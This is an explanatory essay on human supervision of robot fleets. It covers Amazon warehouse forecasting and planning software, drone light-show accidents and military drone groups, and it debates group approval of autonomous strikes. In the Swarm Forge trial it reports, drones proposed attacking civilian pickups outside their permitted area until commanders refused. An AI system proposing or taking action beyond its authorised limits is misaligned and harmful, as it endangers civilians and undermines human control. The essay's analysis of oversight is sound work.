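- The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is a pixel, and predicts the next picture.
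- The graph-floor model treats the floor as a network of connected locations and passes information along the connections.

A model forecasts a full minute by predicting one step, then using that prediction as the new state of the floor to predict the next. For the robot-centric model, a simple program applies the predicted actions and makes a robot wait if another has already reserved the space it needs.

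*DeepFleet* tested 60-second forecasts on seven days of data from seven floors that the researchers had kept out of the training set. The position error is the average distance between a robot's predicted and actual paths after adjusting the timing to make them match as closely as possible. The congestion error is the error in predicting the share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way.

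| Model | Weights | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

If a set of trips takes 100 seconds but would take 80 with no other robots in the way, the robots lose 20 percent of their time to congestion. A model with an error of 3.4 percent would forecast that loss as 19.3 or 20.7 percent. With the image-floor model's error, the forecast would be 57 percent. That model also predicted that robots would jump long distances from one second to the next.

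The robot-centric model did best on most measures, although the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots would load and unload. The models differed in size and training data as well as design, which makes a direct comparison difficult. The researchers compared the models only with one another. Comparing them with a simple rule, such as assuming that congestion in the next minute will match the last, would have shown how much the models add.

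### Forecasts, advice and commands

Amazon's descriptions of what the DeepFleet models do in its warehouses are inconsistent. When Amazon announced the models in 2025, it said they would coordinate robots' movements and improve the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. Amazon Science later wrote that DeepFleet could already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, and that this increased efficiency by 10 percent. But the same article also says that the company is initially using the models to predict congestion, and that assigning robots to tasks is a longer-term goal.

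The published tests cover only forecasting. The paper describes a central coordinator that issues tasks to the robots, and lists congestion forecasts, adaptive routing and rescheduling as applications the models could support. The best-supported reading is that DeepFleet forecasts traffic and may advise the planning software, but doesn't command robots directly. Neither of Amazon's announcements explains how the company measured the 10 percent, at how many sites or against what baseline.

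An earlier Amazon model gives a better idea of what forecasts can contribute. Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* describes a network that predicts the delay at each point on the floor over the next minute, in six steps of ten seconds. Each robot's route planner can then avoid the predicted delays. In simulations based on real robot movements, this raised the throughput of sorting centres by 4.4 percent. The network also reduced errors in estimated travel times by 30 to 40 percent compared with the methods Amazon was using.

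A minute's warning of a jam gives a supervisor time to read an alert and close a lane or hold back new tasks. The forecast is more reliable for an area than for a single robot. Even the best DeepFleet model has an average position error of nearly nine metres, so it can't reliably predict which two robots will meet at a junction, but it can estimate how congested the floor will be.

A forecast could also supply the expected figures that fleet-wide fault detection needs, but Amazon hasn't published a test of this use. Fault detection would probably miss a jam that happens every evening, because a model trained on past traffic would forecast it. The forecast would also probably look wrong whenever the planner acted on it and prevented a jam, so the log has to record what the planner changed.

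*Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), an article on Amazon's website, says the company's managers constantly monitor dozens of dashboards while dealing with breakdowns and moving staff around. Project Eluna is an AI system that combines live and past data from a whole building, predicts bottlenecks and recommends what to do. For example, a manager can ask it where to move people to avoid a bottleneck. Amazon planned to try it at a warehouse in Tennessee in late 2025, starting with sorting. A person still makes the decision, but automation bias remains a risk.

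BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that in June Amazon presented an upgraded mobile warehouse robot that responds to conversational prompts. However, in February 2026 Amazon said it had stopped using Blue Jay, the system of coordinated robot arms that it had announced alongside Eluna four months earlier.

A supervisor would also benefit from knowing why a model predicts a jam. Amazon has advertised for a researcher to develop ways of interpreting the DeepFleet models, which suggests that the company doesn't consider this problem solved.

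### A mixed fleet in a working warehouse

Amazon's warehouses mostly use robots of similar size, but many industrial sites mix small carriers with forklifts, which are longer and need room to turn. A planner that treats every robot as a point on a grid can send a forklift around a corner that its rear end won't clear.

*From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, 2026) presents SCALE, a system for overseeing coordinated robot fleets in real time. Before SCALE approves a move, it marks every point on the map that the robot's body would sweep over and checks whether another robot's move needs any of those points. This is much faster than comparing the exact shapes of each pair of robots. On 10,000 planning problems with 2 to 20 robots, a planner using the quick check solved 90 percent within half a second, compared with 23 percent using the exact comparison.

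SCALE also changes the order in which robots pass a shared point when one is late. Suppose a forklift is due to cross a junction before a carrier, but a person blocks the forklift for two minutes. Under a fixed order, the carrier and the robots behind it wait. SCALE can let the carrier go first, provided neither robot has started its part of the crossing. In simulated groups of 50 robots with random delays, reordering cut the average time to finish from 793 to 648 seconds. However, the plan on the supervisor's screen may no longer show which robot will go first.

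Cao then ran SCALE for three days in a working warehouse with 100 robots and 274 storage locations. The robots completed about 30,000 tasks, or roughly 100 per robot per day. The software revised its schedule every ten seconds. Planning the paths took 0.7 to 1.8 seconds each time, and total computing time stayed well below ten seconds.

The deployment shows that the method can keep up with a real fleet of this size. It doesn't show that the warehouse became more productive, because Cao didn't run another system there for comparison. The reported throughput gain of more than 30 percent comes from a simulation with 300 robots.

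That simulation also shows that a short trial can fail to alert a supervisor to a serious problem. It covered three days and included lost messages, slow starts and two-minute stops caused by people. One of the two rival systems worked steadily for about 30 hours, so a successful first day would have given no sign of the problem. Its throughput then began to collapse, and by about 42 hours it had almost stopped because deadlocks had built up faster than the robots could clear them. The other rival kept going but needed several interventions to resolve local conflicts.

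Cao describes SCALE as operating without collisions or deadlocks, but doesn't report how often staff intervened during the deployment, which is the most important figure for supervision. The 30,000 completed tasks are compatible with very different rates of intervention. If one task in 1,000 needed a person, staff would have intervened ten times a day. If one in 20 did, they would have intervened 500 times a day, or about once every three minutes around the clock.

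### Letting people onto the floor

People still have to go near the robots in more automated warehouses. Amazon says its newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30 percent more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering. These employees are the most likely to have to enter a robot area, for example to pick up a fallen package or recover a stalled robot.

An access zone is a part of the floor that the software closes to robots while someone is inside. The order of the steps is important. Suppose a technician needs to reach a package ten metres from the nearest gate:

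1. The technician marks the area around the package and the path to it.
2. The planner stops clearing robots to enter, and those already inside drive out or stop.
3. The software checks that every robot in or near the zone has confirmed that it has left or stopped.
4. Only then does the gate unlock.
5. The robots restart only after the technician has left and closed the gate.

The third step protects the technician from a robot with a broken radio. If nine of ten robots confirm and the tenth doesn't respond, the software can't determine where the tenth is or whether it is moving. The gate should stay locked until someone finds the robot or cuts its power.

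A zone can also fail because the technician marks the wrong aisle or walks past its edge. Amazon's sensor vest lets nearby robots detect the wearer, so the protected area moves with the person. But a vest protects only its wearer, and only if it works, while a closed zone protects anyone inside it. Using both makes it less likely that one mistake will put a robot and a person in the same place.

Some newer robots rely on their own sensors instead. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says Amazon's Proteus robot works alongside people without vests, beacons or barriers. It uses laser scanning to navigate and AI models to interpret its surroundings. Workers have no vest or beacon to forget, but their safety depends on the robot recognising a person who may be crouching behind a cart. Its brakes and speed limits need to let it stop within the shortest distance at which it reliably recognises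 someone.

Closing a zone slows the fleet, so managers under pressure may be tempted to make zones smaller or skip them. A planner that can reorder traffic around a delay, as SCALE does, also helps safety because it reduces the slowdown from each closure.

### Harm from robots and harm from pace

Warehouse work can injure people even when robots are kept away from them. In Ocado's and Amazon's warehouses, robots bring goods to workers who pick out items by hand. If the robots deliver faster, the workers may have to lift, twist and reach more often. Amazon says its robots reduce physical strain by taking over heavy lifting and repetitive work. That can be true of those tasks even if the remaining work becomes more intense.

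Suppose a worker handles 300 items an hour and has to wait for the robots between shelves. If a better planner brings shelves 10 percent more often and the worker keeps up, the worker handles 330 items an hour, or 240 more in an eight-hour shift. A collision log would not record this increase, because no robot has touched anyone.

The two kinds of harm can move in opposite directions. These figures are invented:

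| Injuries per 100 full-time workers a year | Before robots | After robots |
|---|---|---|
| Falls and being struck by vehicles | 2 | 1 |
| Strains from handling goods | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 7 |

The robots would seem to have made the warehouse safer to anyone who counted only collisions and falls. Someone who saw only the total might blame the robots' movements and ask for larger safety zones, which would not prevent the strains.

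Comparing warehouses with and without robots can also mislead, because those with robots may be busier or handle different goods. A fairer test follows the same sites before and after robots arrive, compares them with similar sites that didn't change, and adjusts for hours worked. It should also separate serious injuries from minor ones, because serious injuries could fall while minor ones rise.

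Fleet software already records much of the data needed for such a test, including how often shelves reach each workstation. A supervisor could use the same data during a shift to cap the delivery rate, just as a speed limit caps how fast the robots move.

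## Evidence from drone swarms

A drone operator has few of the advantages of a warehouse operator. Wind pushes the aircraft around, jamming can cut the radio link, and a drone whose motors stop falls on whatever is below. The evidence is also uneven. Accident investigators have examined drone light shows in detail, but most accounts of military drone groups come from defence ministries and the companies that sell the software.

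### Three things called swarms

People use the word "swarm" for at least three arrangements, which leave a person with different decisions to make.

| Arrangement | What a person decides | What the drones work out in flight | Usual last chance to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preplanned light show | Every flight path, before take-off | How to follow the path and react to faults | An order to hold or land the show |
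| Several drones under one operator | A destination or target | Routes and spacing | Manual control or a final approval near the target |
| Drones that share out tasks themselves | The mission, area and permitted targets | Which drone does what, and when | Before the drones start, unless they have to ask again |

Only the last is close to a swarm in the strict sense, so a show of 500 drones can involve less machine decision-making than an attack by three drones.

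### The Orlando light show

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched a holiday show of about 500 drones at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Some collided soon after take-off. One, weighing about a kilogram, hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest and seriously injured him.

The fullest accounts of the drone show are NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* and WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local news story about the agency's final findings. The NTSB investigators did not travel to the scene. Their evidence included video of the show, the company's account, and memory cards from about 42 recovered drones.

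| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 days before the show | Sky Elements reduces its standard geofence buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop keeps the old setting |
| During setup | About five drones do not accept the launch data, and the crew troubleshoots the Wi-Fi |
| About 5 minutes before the show | All 500 drones are on the network |
| Between then and take-off | The crew restarts the whole fleet, removes two drones that still show faults, arms the rest and starts the countdown |
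| Lift-off, about 6:30 pm | The drones are meant to rise in even layers but do not |
| Move to the first formation | Drones shift position and height, collide and fall, and one flies towards the audience |
| Afterwards | The pilot lets the remaining drones finish the show, and they land without further incident |

The crew had placed the centre of the show about 5 metres from its correct position, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several paths crossed during take-off. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre correctly over the launch site.

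The published findings don't cover how the software matched drones to paths, but an example shows how a small offset could make paths cross. Suppose ten drones stand in a row, a metre apart, and software gives each one the path that starts nearest to it. If the software places all the paths 5 metres too far to the right, the five drones on the right get the paths meant for the five on the left. The drones on the left get the remaining paths, which start beyond the right end of the row, so they have to fly across the others to reach them.

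The crew had also entered the show's heading incorrectly, which rotated the show by about 7 degrees. The displacement from such an error grows with distance from the point of rotation. A drone 100 metres away would be about 12 metres out of place. In Orlando, the misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

### What the crew could see

After the restart, every system showed green except those on the two drones that the crew removed. The display evidently showed whether each drone was ready, but not whether the show was in the right place. According to the preliminary report, the file with the final flight paths had never been sent to the drones. WDBO reported that when the crew moved the show's centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. Its account doesn't make clear whether the other two were the ones removed.

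A second person with a site plan could have noticed before take-off that the centre and heading were wrong, but Sky Elements had no formal process for an independent check. Once all the drones were on the network, the crew had about five minutes to restart and arm the fleet, which left little time for such a check.

The uneven lift-off was the first visible sign of trouble in the air. Neither account gives the time between that sign and the first collision. Once a drone lost control, the crew had almost no time to protect anyone below, since an object dropped from 30 metres reaches the ground in about two and a half seconds.

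A geofence is a boundary that triggers an automatic response when a drone crosses it. In Orlando, the mistake in the heading rotated both the flight paths and the geofence, which put the geofence too close to the audience. The geofence's larger buffer also reduced the protected area, presumably because it let a stray drone fly further out before the system acted.

The pilot watched the remaining drones by eye and on the ground station's display, and judged that letting them continue was safer than pausing the show, given the steps a pause involved, the flight paths and the difficulty of recovering drones in mid-air. The drones landed without incident, but that doesn't prove continuing was safer. They presumably flew the rest of the show in the wrong place, behind the wrong fence. But an immediate landing might have put some of them in the lake or on top of one another, so the pilot had no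 plainly safe option by then.

Sky Elements told the NTSB that it had since allowed more time for setup, expanded pilot training and required a chief pilot or second-in-command to check the show before launch. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, suspended a pilot's licence over multiple safety violations at the show.

### When the fence works and the drone still falls outside

The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, examined a show where automatic limits failed in a different way. The show used 540 drones, including the model that flew in Orlando, in a flight area about 50 metres across. A 60-metre-wide strip around it was closed to the public. One drone climbed out of the formation to 196 metres, beyond its geofence, and its motors cut out automatically. It landed in a hedge 50 metres outside the closed strip, at least 110 metres from the flight area.

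The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimate of its height. Its controller calculated that the drone was sinking and added thrust. If the geofence used the same faulty estimate, it may also have acted late. The other 539 drones could not respond, because drones in a preplanned show don't normally compare one another's behaviour.

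The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* found that the control software could not actively alert a pilot when the wind exceeded the limit. Someone preparing hundreds of drones for launch therefore had to remember to check for a dangerous wind reading. The operator also had no system to ensure that all its pilots could use every feature of the software. It now requires two approved pilots at every show and flies single drones beforehand to test the wind.

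### One pilot and 18,825 drones

US rules limit each pilot and visual observer to one small drone at a time, so drone light shows need waivers. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) let Sky Elements fly up to 18,825 drones under one pilot near Blue Ridge, Texas, between 26 September and 31 October 2026. That is almost 38 times as many as in Orlando.

The waiver replaces the one-drone limit with conditions on the whole operation. It requires one visual observer for every 500 drones, which means 38 for the largest permitted show. A second licensed pilot must agree to the final plan and sign the checklist, although a "Virtual Co-Pilot" process can replace the second pilot for one class of drone. Any change that could affect the flight or safety areas requires a new checklist. Following that procedure would have given the Orlando crew a formal reason to stop and check after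 they moved the show's centre.

Each drone also has two fences. Crossing the inner one makes the drone return or land, and crossing the outer one cuts its motors. Spectators must stay out of a further area, whose width depends on how far a drone could travel sideways as it falls. Without air resistance, an object takes about 8.8 seconds to fall from the waiver's maximum height of 1,250 feet (381 metres). At a sideways speed of 5 metres a second, it would land 44 metres away. Air resistance prolongs the fall, so wind can carry the drone farther and a real safety area needs to be larger.

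The waiver also fixes in advance when the pilot has to end a show:

| Event | Required response |
|---|---|
| Loss of the positioning signal for more than a minute | Hold the show and land |
| Five or more drones behave abnormally | Hold the show and land |
| Three drones hit the outer fence | Land immediately |
| A drone catches fire in flight | Land immediately |
| Two drones collide and don't go into a normal automatic fault response | Land immediately |

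Under these terms, the pilot in Orlando would have had to land the other drones after the collisions. A fixed rule spares the pilot a hard decision in a few seconds, but the operator still has to design and rehearse a safe way to land thousands of drones from the middle of a formation.

A fixed limit on faults also becomes stricter as the fleet grows. Suppose each drone independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of behaving abnormally during a show. With 500 drones, five or more would behave abnormally in only about one show in 6,000. With 18,825 drones, an average of nearly 19 would behave abnormally, and almost every show would have to stop. Larger shows therefore need much more reliable drones, or their operators will be tempted to interpret "abnormal" narrowly. The waiver already excludes expected responses such as landing with a low battery.

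Another condition is that the pilot and observers must be able to determine each drone's position, height and direction. Nobody can do this by eye for 18,825 drones, so in practice they rely on the ground station, which has to display these readings live and raise an alarm if a drone crosses a geofence or loses its link.

The standard US rules also require the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone, so companies that deliver parcels have needed individual approvals to fly beyond visual range. In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules for these flights. Companies would be responsible for largely automated operations, and staff would monitor the aircraft instead of steering them. Light shows don't test that arrangement, because their crews and observers are on site.

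### Group control in Ukraine

Drone groups in the war in Ukraine have to fly without a rehearsed route and often without satellite positioning. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) described Russia and Ukraine as competing to automate targeting and to make drones work together. By late 2026, Ukraine was using a simpler form of group control to deliver supplies.

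*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area autonomously, without GPS. The operator can switch between all the drones with a click in a single interface, and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission.

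The operator chooses the destination at the start and handles the delivery at the end, when what is on the ground matters most. But the operator can give full attention to only one drone at a time. Suppose each drone flies by itself for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of manual control. Ignoring the return trip, the fan-out formula gives a limit of six drones. If they arrive 4 minutes apart, none has to wait. If all six arrive together, the last one waits 20 minutes, as long as its outward flight, and may run out of battery. Staggering the launches helps to avoid this.

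The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't give the number of deliveries, operators or lost drones. More aircraft or better weather could also have raised the total, so the figure shows that the unit finds the system useful but not how much of the gain came from group control.

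The ministry also says that flying without GPS makes the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare. This is hard to accept as stated, because according to the same account, secure communications keep the drones on course, and the operator needs a radio link to take over at the end. If a drone reaches its destination and then loses the link, the operator can no longer supervise it. The worst result may be a failed delivery if the drone is carrying supplies, but if it is carrying a bomb, the designers have to decide in advance whether it should continue without a person.

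### Five drones and one button

InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of an August article by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, describes a test of that last stage that a journalist watched on a farm in Maryland. Auterion, which makes drone software, ran the demonstration. Five small quadcopters took off and formed a V. Their target was a Cold War-era British tank at the other end of a field.

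The operator zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone and selected five groups of pixels on the tank, one for each drone. The operator then lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, flew the last 200 metres autonomously and hit the side of the tank one after another.

Each drone locks on to its assigned part of the image, so it can follow the tank if the tank moves. The operator chooses the target and the aim points, and the software steers the drones. The last described chance to intervene is just before the operator presses the button. If the drones flew at 20 metres a second, a plausible speed chosen for illustration, the flight would take ten seconds. An operator with an abort command could use it if someone walked into view early on, but would struggle to check five camera feeds in that time.

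Manson's account is independent evidence that the drones could hit a large vehicle standing alone in a field after a person had identified it. The demonstration didn't test whether they would keep tracking the right target if two similar vehicles crossed paths, or if smoke or a building hid the tank for a few seconds.

Auterion had already used live charges in January. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, one operator directed three drones at three separate targets at the same time. The company called this a global first. The targets were inflatable tanks, and the Pentagon published a video of the test.

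Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Manson that drones with its technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, including hundreds in which AI helped to recognise the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said they couldn't comment. The drones in those strikes acted alone, so even if the figure is right, it isn't evidence of how well a group coordinates in combat.

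### Drones that divide the work

*Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that Ukraine's army uses small groups of armed drones running software from the US start-up Swarmer. The drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when, so they can continue after losing contact with their operator.

Reassigning tasks changes what an operator has approved. Suppose drone A carries a small charge and drone B a large one. The operator sends A to attack a vehicle near a house and B to attack a bunker. If A fails and B takes over its task, the group is still attacking an approved target, but with a weapon that may destroy the house. A list of approved targets would not prevent this, so the software also needs a record of which drones may attack each target.

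An operator can't review every possible assignment of drones to targets beforehand. There are 120 ways to assign five drones to five targets, one each, and more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten drones to ten targets. It is more practical to approve rules, such as "no large charge within 100 metres of a building", and have a separate program check each new assignment against them.

Other recent tests let drones find targets as well as share them out. *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026) describes how soldiers from Australia, the United States and Britain programmed swarms that picked out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain, England. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a single Swedish drone. A person drew the map that determined where the drone could look for a target, but did not choose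 which target it would hit.

### The white pickups

The most informative result about human control comes from Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for which 27 companies, including Auterion, qualified. In a June 2026 trial, drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. A defence official told Manson that some drones proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area, and that the human commanders refused.

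The official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training, in which they had learned to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in a desert. The drones misidentified the trucks and also proposed targets where they had no permission to attack. A simple program that compares a target's coordinates with the approved boundary would have caught the second error without needing to recognize trucks. But only better recognition or a person's refusal could have protected an identical pickup parked just inside the boundary.

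The trial shows that human review can catch a serious mistake. The official didn't say how many correct and incorrect proposals the commanders received or how long they had to consider each one, so the result doesn't show how reliably they would catch such mistakes under pressure.

The official described people in these trials as "over the loop", meaning that drones may find and attack a target autonomously but a commander confirms the choice. It is unclear from this label whether the drones could still attack if the link failed. They could if they needed only the absence of an objection, but not if they had to wait for the commander's confirmation.

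### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Auterion's demonstration on the farm would fit that description, because the operator chose the tank and each aim point. A drone group that selected its own targets inside an approved area would normally count as autonomous. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They assess the weapon and its planned uses, but not what is in the area on a particular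 day.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a stricter rule, an international law banning machines that can decide to kill people without human control. Meier told Manson that Auterion wants to be able to supply fully autonomous targeting if customers ask for it, but considers its use a political decision and won't take part in making it. For now, he said, a human commander always checks a target that AI has selected before a drone may strike.

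### Does approving a group keep a person in control?

The argument for group approval is that people still make the decisions that need judgement. Before any drone takes off, a commander can consider which area, which kinds of target and how much force to allow. Auterion quotes Meier as arguing that "software has to do the heavy lifting, while humans make the decisions." The OFFSET exercise gives this some support, since its commanders could direct large groups through preset tactics but felt overloaded when they had to pick robots one by one.

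Approving each attack separately can also give a false sense of control. If 50 drones propose targets at once and a commander spends 20 seconds on each, the last decision comes nearly 17 minutes after the proposal. By then, a vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 11 kilometres away, and the commander would be relying on outdated information.

The objection is that an approval for a group can go out of date in the same way. A commander may approve attacks on armoured vehicles in an empty square kilometre for the next ten minutes. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cross that area in 72 seconds, and a tank can stop beside a hospital. The drones would still be attacking an approved kind of target inside the approved area, but the commander might never have agreed to that attack.

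A supporter can reply that the approval should be narrower. It could expire after one minute instead of ten, or apply only to a particular vehicle that a person has seen. The drones could also ask again when anything important changes, as *GURU* proposes for exceptions in general. This answers part of the objection, but it relies on software to recognise which changes are important. Drones that mistake a civilian pickup for a military one may detect no important change and so not ask again. If all the drones use the same recognition software, they will probably make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence.

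Asking again also requires a working link, and jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones autonomy. Opponents can fairly say that the person will tend to be cut off when conditions are worst. Supporters can answer that a drone without a link can break off its attack, as the directive already requires of a weapon that can neither stay within its intended limits nor get further input. But an enemy could then stop attacks by jamming the radio. An armed force unwilling to accept this has to let the drones attack on the basis of the earlier approval.

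The commander's approval is more likely to remain valid when the target is fixed, such as a bunker, and the area around it is empty. The group could then replace a failed drone with an identical one without asking, because this changes little. Switching to another target, using a larger weapon or attacking a place where people have arrived changes what the commander agreed to, so it needs a new decision.
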